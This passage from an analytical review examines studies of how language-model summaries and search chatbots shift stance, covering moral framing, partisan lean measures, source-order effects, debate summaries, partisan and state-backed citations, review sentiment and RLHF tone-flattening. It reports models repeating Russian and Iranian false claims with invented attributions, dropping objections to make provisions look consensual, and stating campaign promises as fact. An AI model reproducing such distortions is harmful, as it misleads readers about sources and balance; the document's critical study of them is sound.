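The crowd and the experts both liked the classifier's list best, though the crowd's ratings rose by only a quarter of a point and the experts' by more than a point. With just 24 articles in the expert test, its only statistically reliable difference was between the plain summaries and the rest.

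Using the classifier's list to keep the moral words lowered factual consistency only slightly, by about 2% for Llama, 3% for DeepSeek and 4% for Command R+. Simply asking for the moral framing lowered it by between 8% and 13%. Perhaps a vague request encourages a model to add its own moralising, while a list keeps it closer to the words the journalist used.

The experts' comments partly support this. The experts sometimes complained that a summary had added moral language to a passage that was neutral in the article. Based on the published percentages, they made about seven such comments on the direct method and one each on the plain prompt and the classifier's list. But they also made about eleven on the model's own list and six on the human list, so a list doesn't reliably prevent the problem. A model that has to fit in many charged words may attach some of them to events that the journalist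 described neutrally.

Quotations are a safer way to keep strong language because an accurate quotation preserves the wording and attributes the stance to the speaker. They made up 9% of the articles' text but contained 16% of the moral words. The articles had 4.3 quotations on average, compared with 1.2 in plain summaries and between 3.3 and 4 in summaries written from a list. A prompt that asks for the most important quotations might achieve much of the same benefit without a list, but Liscio and colleagues didn't test one.

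### Do summaries lean towards the Democrats?

If models can add moral language, they might also add their own politics. Vijay and colleagues make this claim most directly. They used Google News to collect 20,344 articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. LLaMA 7B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and PaLM 2 each summarised every article three times: once with no political instruction, once for the Democratic side and once for the Republican side.

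The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the default summaries from the partisan ones. An accuracy of 50% means that a classifier is guessing, so the two kinds of summary look alike to it. Their measure is the difference between two accuracies:

Polarization Index = accuracy at telling Democratic from default summaries − accuracy at telling Republican from default summaries

If the accuracies are 55% and 60%, the index is −5. The default summaries are harder to tell apart from the Democratic ones, which Vijay and colleagues interpret as a lean towards the Democrats.

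The average index was −2.8. By topic, it ranged from −2.1 for LGBTQ+ rights to −3.6 for guns, where PaLM 2 had the most extreme result, −9.5. Vicuna averaged −0.04 and leaned slightly Republican on guns and healthcare, so the version Vijay and colleagues published in 2025 is not quite right to describe the lean as consistent across all topics and models. The classifiers were not much better than guessing, with an average accuracy of 55% for Democratic summaries and 58% for Republican ones. Even summaries written to suit a party were therefore hard to tell from the default summaries.

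The index can't separate a model's lean from that of the articles, because nobody scored the articles. If most of the gun control articles favoured stricter laws, a perfectly faithful summariser's default summaries would resemble its Democratic ones, and its index would be negative. The index also depends on how a model writes when told to be partisan. If its Republican summaries are full of stock phrases and its Democratic ones are subtler, the Republican ones will be easier to spot, even if the default summaries are neutral.

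In the 2025 version's example, the article is about several schools in New Mexico that had received hoax calls about shootings. The default summary says the incidents highlight "the urgent need for gun control" and continues like an editorial, in almost the same words as the Democratic summary. If the article was a plain report of the hoaxes, the model added a stance. If it was an editorial calling for gun control, the model repeated its stance without attribution. Both would be faults, but only the first would reveal a political lean in the model. The index does not distinguish between them.

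Scoring each article alongside its summary avoids the problem. Xia and colleagues did this for browser summaries of news, and softening was the more common change. Another solution is to give a model equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, as *When Bigger Isn't Better* did in one test. The models generally underrepresented centrist views and overrepresented partisan content, which isn't the same as favouring one party. Neither study tested the four models that Vijay and colleagues used, so the question remains open for those models. But the index alone is weak evidence of a general pro-Democratic lean in AI summaries.

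Prompts that ask for fairness have had mixed success. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, they could shift the balance of left and right content in summaries, though the effect varied by model. They hardly changed how closely a summary's sentiment towards the most-mentioned people and organisations matched that of its sources. They also led models to mention fewer of the people and organisations in the articles.

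### What comes first, and what is most heated

The order and length of the sources can also affect a summary. In PoliSum, all 11 models took more words from the first passage than from later ones. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did this least, but they still favored the first passage more than the human-written summaries did. Longer passages also had an advantage, though a smaller one.

Deas and McKeown also expected the models to take more from emotionally arousing passages, but the models took less from both the most heated passages and the calmest ones. Human writers did the same to a lesser extent. Passages at either extreme may express views that the others don't share. If so, a summary of "the left" or "the right" will tend to leave out the views of its angriest members, which weakens the stance even if the summary reports every remaining view accurately. But the measure counts shared words,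 so a model that paraphrased a furious passage in calm language would appear to have ignored it.

*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) directly tested whether the order of source articles affects a summary. Ma used 40 sets of three news articles about abortion: one supporting abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. The articles in each set were matched for length. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set in all six possible orders. Ma compared each overview with its source articles using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. An article scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher when it came first than when it came second or third, with no reliable difference between the latter two positions.

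The effect is modest, with position explaining 4% to 7% of the variation in scores. Two other measures, shared wording and factual support, showed no reliable difference. The study also covers only one model and one topic. An overview can be closer in meaning to one article without sharing its stance, since it could use the first article's vocabulary and still represent all three fairly. Ma raises the possibility that Google's AI Overviews favour higher-ranked search results in this way, but the experiment didn't test them.

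*When Bigger Isn't Better* reports no significant effect of article order in 13 open-weight models. This seems to contradict Ma, but the study's fairness scores don't record which side benefits. One score, for example, is the gap between the most and least represented political positions. If the first article shifts a summary to the left in one order and to the right in another, the gap can be the same both times. These models could therefore slightly favour the first article without this showing up in the results.

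### Whether objections survive in summaries of debates

In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise European Parliament debates. The summaries tended to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate. They represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and left-of-centre parties better than others. The difference between parties arose mainly because the summaries left speakers out, rather than misreporting them.

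Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't help. Summarising each speech separately, under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal, and then combining the results reduced the disadvantage of speaking in the middle for every model, but the gaps between parties and languages remained.

A summary could mention every speaker and still make a proposal look more popular than it was. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect this. For each numbered provision that members are debating, a language model classifies each statement in the debate as supporting it, attacking it or doing neither. The model also identifies how the statements relate to each other, then repeats both steps for the summary.

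Every provision gets a strength between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that support and opposition balance. Each statement starts with a strength of 0.2, which other statements can raise or lower. Two statements on the same side, with strengths *a* and *b*, have a combined strength of *a* + *b* − *ab*. The strength of the provision is then:

strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (combined support − combined attack)

Suppose two statements support a provision and two attack it, each with a strength of 0.2. Each side has a combined strength of 0.36, so the provision scores 0.5. If the summary drops one of the attacks, the score rises to 0.58, and if it drops both, the score rises to 0.68, even though everything left in the summary is still accurate.

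The researchers tried this on summaries that Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku wrote of two debates. One provision calling for the EU's Better Regulation programme to continue scored 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Sonnet's summary contained five statements in support and six against, while Haiku's had three in support and one against. One of Haiku's supporting statements begins "The consensus seemed to be", although Sonnet's summary of the same debate includes objections from several members.

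The score of 0.89 probably exaggerates the distortion. Three supporting statements and one attack, all at 0.2, would give a strength of only 0.64. The rest must come from statements in the summary affecting one another's strength. In the debate, a statement can only support or attack an earlier one, but in a summary two statements can affect each other, so two that agree can keep strengthening each other. Summaries may therefore get more extreme scores than debates even when they leave out nothing important.

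The test of whether a summary preserves the overall balance is also very strict. A provision that moves from exactly 0.50 to 0.52 counts as a failure, though no reader would notice the difference. By this test, Sonnet's summaries preserved the balance for 26% of provisions in one debate and 53% in the other, and Haiku's for 19% and 47%.

Sorting the statements is difficult too. Haiku, which sorted them, matched human labels 68% of the time, and the human annotators agreed with each other on 77% of pairs. Haiku counted some statements about economic growth in general as supporting the Better Regulation programme.

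The proportion of arguments in favour is a simpler measure, and it doesn't depend on how the arguments' strengths accumulate. In the debate that included the Better Regulation provision, it averaged 50% across the provisions, compared with 52% in Sonnet's summary and 65% in Haiku's. This gives Cunningham and colleagues a reasonable case that Haiku left out a disproportionate share of the objections, but a much weaker case against Sonnet.

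## Search answers built on partisan and state-backed sites

A model summarising a parliamentary debate works from a fixed set of speeches, but a chatbot with web search picks its own sources. Its choices can influence the stance of an answer before it summarises anything. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced how five models chose sources before the US midterm elections. A model's training ended well before polling day, so it writes search queries to fill the gaps in its knowledge. It gets back a list of pages, much like a person's search results, reads some of them, keeps a handful, and writes an answer that cites them.

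On each of the 18 days up to the election on 3 November 2026, the researchers asked each model the same open question about each of the 35 Senate races, collecting more than 15,750 answers in total. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%, while GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and focused on positions. This is a kind of framing, because a voter who hears mainly who is ahead gets a different picture of a race from one who hears what the candidates want to do, even if every sentence in both answers is neutral.

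The models also used different sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government sites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either, and more than half of its citations were to news. Each model cited a different news outlet most often: AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and *The New York Times* for Grok. When two models answered the same question on the same day, they usually shared less than 10% of their sources.

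### How attribution disappears

A campaign site is a good source for what a candidate promises, as long as the answer attributes the promises to the candidate. Suppose a website called the Leeford Beacon looks like a local newspaper but belongs to supporters of the party that runs the council, and it publishes the sentence "The night bus has transformed Leeford." A chatbot citing that page could attribute the claim to the ruling party's supporters. It could write "according to the Leeford Beacon", which names the source but leaves the reader thinking it is a newspaper. Or it could write "The night bus has transformed Leeford" and add a link, with nothing in the sentence to show that this is anyone's opinion.

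Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, measured how often chatbots name their sources. They turned on web search and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 140 articles that Canadian outlets had published in February 2026. The answers linked to at least one Canadian news site 52% of the time but named a Canadian source in the text only 28% of the time. The naming rate ranged from 2% for Gemini to 54% for ChatGPT. When the researchers asked for sources directly, it rose to between 74% (Grok) and 97% (Claude), so the models could name their sources but mostly didn't by default.

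The audit looked for Canadian outlets, so an answer that credited only Reuters would count as naming no source. Bridgman and Owen were also mainly concerned with credit for journalists, and a reader doesn't need to know who first reported a bank's interest rate. But a model that regularly omits the source of a fact may also omit the source of a claim.

Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, an essay by Andrew Hall of Stanford, describes a model presenting campaign promises as fact. Hall asked GPT-5.4 how to vote in a Florida congressional election. The model declined to recommend anyone and offered to compare the candidates instead. Hall complains about its summary of one primary that if a candidate named Rodriguez says he cares about affordability, the model reports that he does. The summary would be fair if it attributed the claim to Rodriguez. Hall argues that a useful adviser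 would also check the claim against the candidate's voting record.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

Naming a source helps only if the reader knows what the source is. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots before the midterms, and its analysts published the results in Politico on 25 September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that resemble local newspapers. The chatbots cited at least one such site in 48.2% of their 168 answers.

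In Alaska, for example, American Independent Media is behind The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, a real local outlet, had to explain that it was not connected to the similarly named Alaska Independent.

The published percentages fit 24 answers per chatbot, which gives the following counts.

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Share |
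|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |

A single answer shifts a percentage by about four points, so the order in the middle of the table means little. Only one answer labeled a site it cited as partisan. NewsGuard calculates this rate from all 168 answers, but 87 of them had no such site to label, so one in 81 is a fairer figure, though still very low.

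Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had been publishing much more often at the time, so the difference may reflect what was available more than any preference in the models. The two shares add up to the overall 48.2%, so no answer cited sites from both sides.

None of this shows that the chatbots adopted the sites' stance. NewsGuard counted citations but did not score how favourable the answers were to either party. An answer can cite a partisan site for the date of a debate, or quote its opinion and then dispute it. The clearest cause for concern is the 13 answers (7.7%) in which a partisan site was the only source named in the answer itself, though the harm still depends on what the chatbot took from the site.

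NewsGuard built its test around 12 of these sites, so the 48.2% figure also doesn't estimate how often voters come across them. Miyazaki and Thompson asked an open-ended question, and the outlets their models used most were all well known. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result. For $4.95 a month, it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, which would supply the labels it found missing. That is no reason to doubt the counts, but Politico did not repeat the test.

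### A party newspaper in Japan

A partisan source can also cause confusion even when it is open about its owner. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models which of 11 parties to vote for in Japan's election that February. They submitted 36,300 invented voter profiles, most of which included an opinion on one issue. When the voter opposed amending the constitution, a model's chance of recommending the Japanese Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Two other parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, were equally left-wing on that issue. When the profile contained no opinion, the models chose the Communists at most 7.3% of the time, so they weren't simply biased towards the party.

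Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which sites the models could access. The Communist Party publishes a free online newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, with a masthead, news stories and signed editorials, while Japan's newspaper publishers have been trying to block AI companies' crawlers from their sites. Party sites were the largest category of source in 42.2% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, compared with 12.9% for national newspapers.

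The two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast don't fit this explanation well. They relied mostly on national newspapers, and the version that searched only the web cited the business daily Nikkei most. Yet the Grok models had the largest shifts towards the Communists, including the one of 98 points. According to the paper, the citation patterns don't explain the differences between models. Perhaps the models had also learned in training to associate these positions with the Communists, who are an old and well-documented party.

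In a separate test, the researchers asked four models to label 30 web addresses as news media or public relations, 100 times each. The models almost always recognised newspapers and broadcasters correctly. The paper's abstract says they "frequently misclassify" the party newspaper *Akahata* as independent journalism, and Free Systems repeats this, but the published rates are less striking. Models labelled a party's news page as news media more than half of the time in only two of the 44 combinations of model and page, and turning on web search did not change that number. So at most two of the four models usually labelled *Akahata* as news media.

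Miyazaki and Hall also accept that calling *Akahata* news isn't clearly a mistake, since it publishes news. For someone reading a summary, the label matters less than whether the answer mentions the party. An answer that began "*Akahata*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reports" would let a reader judge the source without settling what counts as journalism.

### False claims from state-backed sites

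Tests with false claims come closer to measuring whether a chatbot adopts its sources' position, because researchers check what the answer asserts as well as what it cites. In *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) tested the free version of Claude for NewsGuard in late April. They chose ten false claims that Russian outlets or influence operations had spread since January, and ten from Iranian state media or pro-Iran sources. For each claim, they wrote an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request of the kind a propagandist might make.

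Claude repeated the Russian claims in three of the 20 answers to innocent or leading questions, and cited Russian state-affiliated media each time. It repeated the Iranian claims in four of 20. In one case it wrongly confirmed that Human Rights Watch had reported that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying as they tried to cross the Tisza river to avoid the draft. A Russian operation that impersonates credible sources had invented the report. Claude cited a site in the Pravda network, a group of nearly 300 pro-Kremlin sites made to look like ordinary news. It also linked to an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that did not support the claim. The article accurately gave the number of deaths as 45 and did not mention a monthly figure.

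In another case, Claude told the user that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers deserted after going to France for medical treatment. *Le Point* had not reported this, and Claude's source was again a Pravda site. A reader would probably trust a claim attributed to a French magazine more than one with no attribution.

Both errors came in response to leading questions, so they may be partly due to Claude's willingness to accept what a user says. But that can't explain every error, because Claude also answered an innocent question by repeating a false claim that China had announced deals to buy Gulf oil in yuan, citing the Iranian state-controlled *Tehran Times* and a Pravda site.

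Marchl and colleagues describe a sharp increase from seven earlier audits, in which Claude cited Russian state-affiliated sources in 4% of answers to similar questions. The increase is uncertain because there are so few answers. If the true rate were still 4%, three or more cases in 20 would happen by chance about 4% of the time, and probably more often, because errors on two questions about the same claim are likely to occur together. In every earlier audit, Claude repeated the fewest false claims of the chatbots tested.

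Publishing in large volumes may help such sites get into answers. The Pravda network published 6.3 million articles repeating false claims in 2025. Marc Faddoul, who directs the French nonprofit AI Forensics, suggested to NewsGuard that exposing the network could help it. Search engines tend to rank a page higher when many others link to it, and articles that denounce Pravda sites often link to them. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) report that 11 AI tools, when asked typical questions, repeated pro-China false claims more often in Mandarin (33% of answers) than in English (24%). NewsGuard attributes the gap to the sources and systems that the tools rely on in each language.

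These rates come from a hard test. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, its audits use claims in the month they are spreading, and chatbots begin to cite corrections as they appear. So the same question might get a better answer a few weeks later.

A stricter standard counts the citation itself as a failure. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports a 90% chance that a chatbot's answer about the midterms would be materially flawed. Flaws include factual errors, a clear partisan lean and citations to foreign state-controlled outlets. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) likewise gives one combined figure for accuracy, bias and choice of sources. By that standard, an answer that accurately quoted RT to rebut it would fail along with one that repeated its propaganda. Hall, who shares the concern about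 partisan sources, discloses that he is a paid adviser to Forum AI and Meta.

The companies have said little in public about these audits. NewsGuard sent its findings on Claude to Anthropic, which asked about the methodology on Friday 1 May but had not answered the original questions when NewsGuard published the following Monday. In 2025, none of the ten companies that NewsGuard asked to comment on an earlier audit replied, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

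## Product reviews, persuasive texts and the effect of training on tone

A product review has one author, one subject and usually a verdict, so a change of stance is easier to identify than in a search answer that combines several sites. Alessa and colleagues had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. Their framing-change score (φ, defined earlier) is the share of items whose sentiment label changed. For reviews, the score was about 15% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models, and 34.5% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. For interviews, it was between 21.9% and 26.2%.

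The table divides these changes into shifts towards neutral (attenuation) and shifts away from it (added stance). It omits the few labels that switched directly between positive and negative.

| Model | Reviews, towards neutral | Reviews, away from neutral | Interviews, towards neutral | Interviews, away from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.3% | 3.1% | 13.1% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
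| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.9% | 2.4% | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 28.1% | 2.4% | 15.5% | 9.9% |

The most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral, which happened in 6.2% to 7.4% of cases for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Llama models and in 21.2% for Phi-3-mini. Alessa and colleagues infer that models tend to play down praise. That is clearly true of Phi-3-mini, whose summaries were less favourable than the review 23.8% of the time and more favourable 10.7% of the time. But the other three models weakened complaints about as often as praise. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries were less favourable than the review 8.1% of the time and more favourable 7.9% of the time, and the two Llama models were nearly as even.

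Between 8.9% and 13.1% of the interviews went from negative to neutral when summarised, and between 7.3% and 8.6% went from neutral to negative. Some of this is probably noise, since Alessa and colleagues checked their judge only on product reviews. Random mistakes are a poorer explanation for the shift in the reviews, because if the judge mislabelled reviews and summaries equally often, its mistakes would produce about as many moves away from neutral as towards it. However, the judge could still be biased towards labelling short texts neutral.

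While revising *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues added two newer models. In their replies to reviewers, they report that Qwen3 4B changed the label of 27.8% of reviews and 45.9% of interviews, and Gemma 3 27B changed 26.5% and 41.9%. These two models account for the whole rise in the headline rate, from 21.86% in the first version to 26.42% in the final one. Gemma is much larger than the open models in the first version, so changes of stance aren't confined to the smallest and oldest models. Nobody has run the test on models from late 2026.

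According to the replies, these were also the 1,000 longest reviews that fit the length limit, although the first version describes them as a random sample. They averaged about 2,180 tokens, or roughly 1,600 words. A review that long contains many likes and dislikes, and a summary has to leave most of them out. A model probably has fewer chances to change the verdict when it summarizes an ordinary review of three or four sentences.

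### Whether the opening counts for more

One way to change a verdict is to rely too heavily on one part of the text. A review might open with praise and end with the reviewer sending the product back. To measure this, Alessa and colleagues divided each source into three equal parts and calculated how similar the summary was in meaning to each part. Their position score is the share of summaries that were closer to the beginning than to the middle by more than 0.05:

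ψ = (1/n) × Σ 1(s_b > s_m + 0.05)

In this formula, n is the number of summaries, s_b is a summary's similarity to the beginning and s_m is its similarity to the middle. 1(…) equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. A summary with similarities of 0.88 to the beginning and 0.82 to the middle counts as relying on the beginning, but one with 0.86 and 0.82 does not.

The four original models scored between 4.0% and 7.6%, while Qwen3 and Gemma 3 scored between 13.0% and 23.7%. The average differences in similarity were small, at most about 0.03, but too consistent to be due to chance.

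The summaries may still have been fair to the rest of the text. Many reviewers give their opinion in the first line and then explain it, so a good summary should resemble the opening. Alessa and colleagues argue that all parts of an interview are equally valid, but the area chair who oversaw the paper's peer review objected that summarising an interview would then be pointless. Another complaint was that the score leaves out the end of the text, where a reviewer may say they are returning the product.

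The researchers also tried 18 ways of reducing these and other distortions, with little success on stance. For Llama 3 8B, the best method made negative words less likely as the model wrote. It lowered the framing-change score for reviews from 14.5% to 13.6%, but raised the position score from 7.0% to 18.4%. Telling the model to be unbiased and not to alter the sentiment slightly lowered the framing-change score for interviews (21.9% to 21.0%) but slightly raised it for reviews (14.5% to 15.2%).

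### Hotel summaries that score above the reviews

Shoppers see summaries of many reviews more often than summaries of a single review. Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 American hotels with 96,630 customer reviews of the same hotels. They scored the texts from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) with VADER, which looks up words in a list. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews.

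Quan and Shen conclude that AI summaries soften negative feedback and help bad hotels look like good ones. They suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission apply its rules on deception to such summaries. The concern is reasonable, but a single summary's score isn't comparable with the average score of many reviews. If nine reviews score 0.95 and a tenth scores −0.95, the average is 0.76. An accurate summary would report mostly praise and one complaint. VADER would probably score it well above 0.76, because the tool adds up positive and negative words, and a modest surplus of positive ones is enough to bring a text close to 1.

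The same problem could explain why the gap was larger for poorly rated hotels. Their reviews are more divided, so the average falls further below the score of a text that mixes praise and complaints. A fairer test would have people read either the summary or a sample of the reviews, then guess the hotel's rating.

### Effects on buyers and on memory

Alessa and colleagues tested readers in the final version of their study. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, then decided whether to buy. They chose to buy 84% of the time after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. In their replies to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues add that summary readers would have paid 4.5% more for the same product.

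According to the university's account, customers are 32% more likely to buy after reading a chatbot's summary of a review. The difference is actually 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 62% more likely. More importantly, the researchers deliberately picked summaries in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review positive. Only 3.7% to 4.0% of the review summaries by the four original models contained this error. The experiment shows, unsurprisingly, that such an error can affect whether someone buys, but not that AI summaries in general make people buy more.

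Some of the gap may also come from the summaries' format rather than their stance. A short, tidy summary could make a product more appealing than 1,600 rambling words, even if it kept every complaint. A third group reading accurate summaries of the same reviews would have separated the two effects.

People who buy from a summary have usually not seen the product, but Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno tested whether an inaccurate summary can influence people who saw an event themselves. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes their experiment, which they published in September 2026. The 328 participants watched a 25-second animation of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction, which had a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other. One or two days later they read a summary and answered 12 questions, each with two possible answers. Of those whose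 summary matched the video, 83.6% remembered the sign correctly. Of those whose summary named the wrong sign, 44.8% did, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers added the wrong sign to the AI-written summaries themselves, so that everyone in a group saw the same error. In a separate test, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 20 summaries of the videos, and 19 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The experiment with participants didn't test the effect of leaving out the main event, which may affect memory differently from naming the wrong sign.

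It is also hard to tell whether people's memories had changed or whether those who were unsure about the sign trusted the summary and gave its answer. Either way, they were wrong about something they had watched. The error concerned a fact rather than a stance, but people seem unlikely to be better at resisting a summary's stance towards a text they have never read.

### Paraphrases sound less persuasive

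A summary may lose force simply because it leaves things out, but a paraphrase can keep everything. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) tests whether models make a text less persuasive when told only to paraphrase it.

The researchers began with short passages from sources that try to influence people, including propaganda, clickbait, requests for donations and presidential debates. Models rewrote the passages to sound more or less persuasive. For each of 2,697 pairs, three people chose the version with more persuasive language and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. This gave a score from −3 to 3, with positive scores meaning the original was more persuasive. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the scores, and its predictions correlated closely with them (0.845).

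They then asked five models to paraphrase 200 new passages, without mentioning persuasion. Each model made the passages less persuasive on average. For Llama 3 70B, the predicted score was 0.77. Human raters gave its paraphrases an average of 1.13, where 1 is a marginal difference in persuasiveness and 2 a moderate one.

The choice of passages may explain part of this. Text written to be highly persuasive has more room to become milder than stronger, and a careless paraphrase of clickbait will probably be less effective than the original. Length may also matter. In the training pairs, the difference in length alone had a correlation of 0.388 with the human scores, so Llama's paraphrases may have lost some points if they were a little shorter.

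A small change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, could reverse the effect even when the user's request stayed the same. When Llama 3 was given the role of a tabloid journalist in the system prompt, its typical paraphrase was more persuasive than the original. In the role of a centre-right politician, it still made passages milder on average, but as a right-wing or extreme right-wing politician it did not. Someone using a summariser inside another company's product can't see the system prompt, so they can't tell whether it affects the tone.

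The study measured how persuasive a text sounds, not how many people it persuades. A plain sentence may persuade a sceptical reader better than a pushy one.

### How preference training could flatten tone

Pauli and colleagues measured the change but did not explain it. One possible cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train models on human preferences. For summarising, developers first train a model to imitate example summaries. People then compare pairs of summaries, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which ones people prefer. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its summaries get higher scores from the reward model.

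A model that chases the reward too hard may find odd ways of pleasing the reward model, such as padding its summaries. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving too far from a *reference model*, usually the version that existed before the last stage. The training aims to maximise:

J = average of [ R(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here x is the source text, y is a summary and R is the reward. The term π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would write that summary, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model would. The average of the logarithm is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and β sets its weight.

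Suppose the model has become four times as likely as the reference model to write a certain summary. The logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.14. If the change improves the reward by less than that, it isn't worth making.

Researchers have blamed this kind of training for different effects. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that it makes summaries more confident, and Quan and Shen suggest that training for helpfulness and engagement makes them more positive. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, argue that it makes them neutral, and they trained models to test this. They used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, all chosen for their clear positive or negative sentiment.

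Their main measure is *sentiment variance*. A classifier gives every summary a sentiment score, and the variance is the average squared distance of those scores from their mean. If four summaries score −0.8, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the mean is 0 and the variance is 0.34. Halving every score would cut the variance by 75%, to 0.085, so percentage changes in variance look bigger than the changes in the scores.

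Krasitskii and colleagues report that RLHF reduced sentiment variance by 30% to 40%. If all the scores moved proportionally towards the mean, they would end up 16% to 23% closer to it. Variance doesn't measure whether each summary kept its source's stance, because it could stay the same even if a model turned every positive text negative and every negative text positive.

They also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the classifier's probabilities for the source (P) with those for the summary (Q):

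JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The measure is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Reversing a text's sentiment would count as a large change. The measure rose from 0.082 before preference training to 0.145 after it.

Three annotators who compared 50 pairs of summaries also noticed the change, rating expressiveness at 3.4 on average before RLHF and 2.1 after it. The sample is small, but this is the most direct evidence in the study that the training flattened the tone.

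### Problems with the explanation

Krasitskii and colleagues mainly blame the penalty, arguing that it discourages rare and emotional words, so a stronger penalty produces flatter summaries. The table below shows their results for different values of β and for direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected summaries without a separate reward model.

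| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | none | 0.210 | none |
| RLHF | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| RLHF | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| RLHF | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

None of the three RLHF settings produced a fall between 30% and 40%, though their average is 40%. The bigger problem is that the variance fell to 0.073 with a stronger penalty. The penalty applies to differences from the reference model, which has the highest variance in the table, so strengthening it should have brought the variance back towards 0.210.

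The formula makes this clearer. The model that maximises J writes each summary with a probability proportional to:

π_ref(y|x) × exp( R(x, y) ÷ β )

Suppose the reference model writes an emotional summary half the time and a flat one half the time, and the flat one gets a reward 0.1 higher. After training, the best model would write the emotional version 12% of the time with β = 0.05, 27% with β = 0.10 and 38% with β = 0.20. With a very large β, the share would approach 50%. So a larger β, meaning a stronger penalty, keeps more of the summaries emotional even when the reward model scores them lower.

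The reported pattern could still be real. Training rarely reaches the best possible model, and with more than two kinds of summary the variance may not change smoothly with β. A very flat reference model would also explain the pattern, but Krasitskii and colleagues identify the reference as the model from the first stage of training, which has a variance of 0.210. Before accepting their account, one would want to see runs with no penalty and with a very strong one. The very strong penalty should reproduce the reference model almost exactly, so a variance far below 0.210 in that run would suggest a mistake in the training or the labelling.

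Their second piece of evidence comes from a method they call policy attribution, which splits each training update into the parts due to the reward, the penalty and *clipping*, a limit on how much a single update can change the model. The method then estimates whether each part made emotional words more or less likely. Krasitskii and colleagues conclude that the penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative attribution on these words.

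| Part of the training objective | Positive attribution | Negative attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Penalty | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Clipping | 0.25 | 0.75 |

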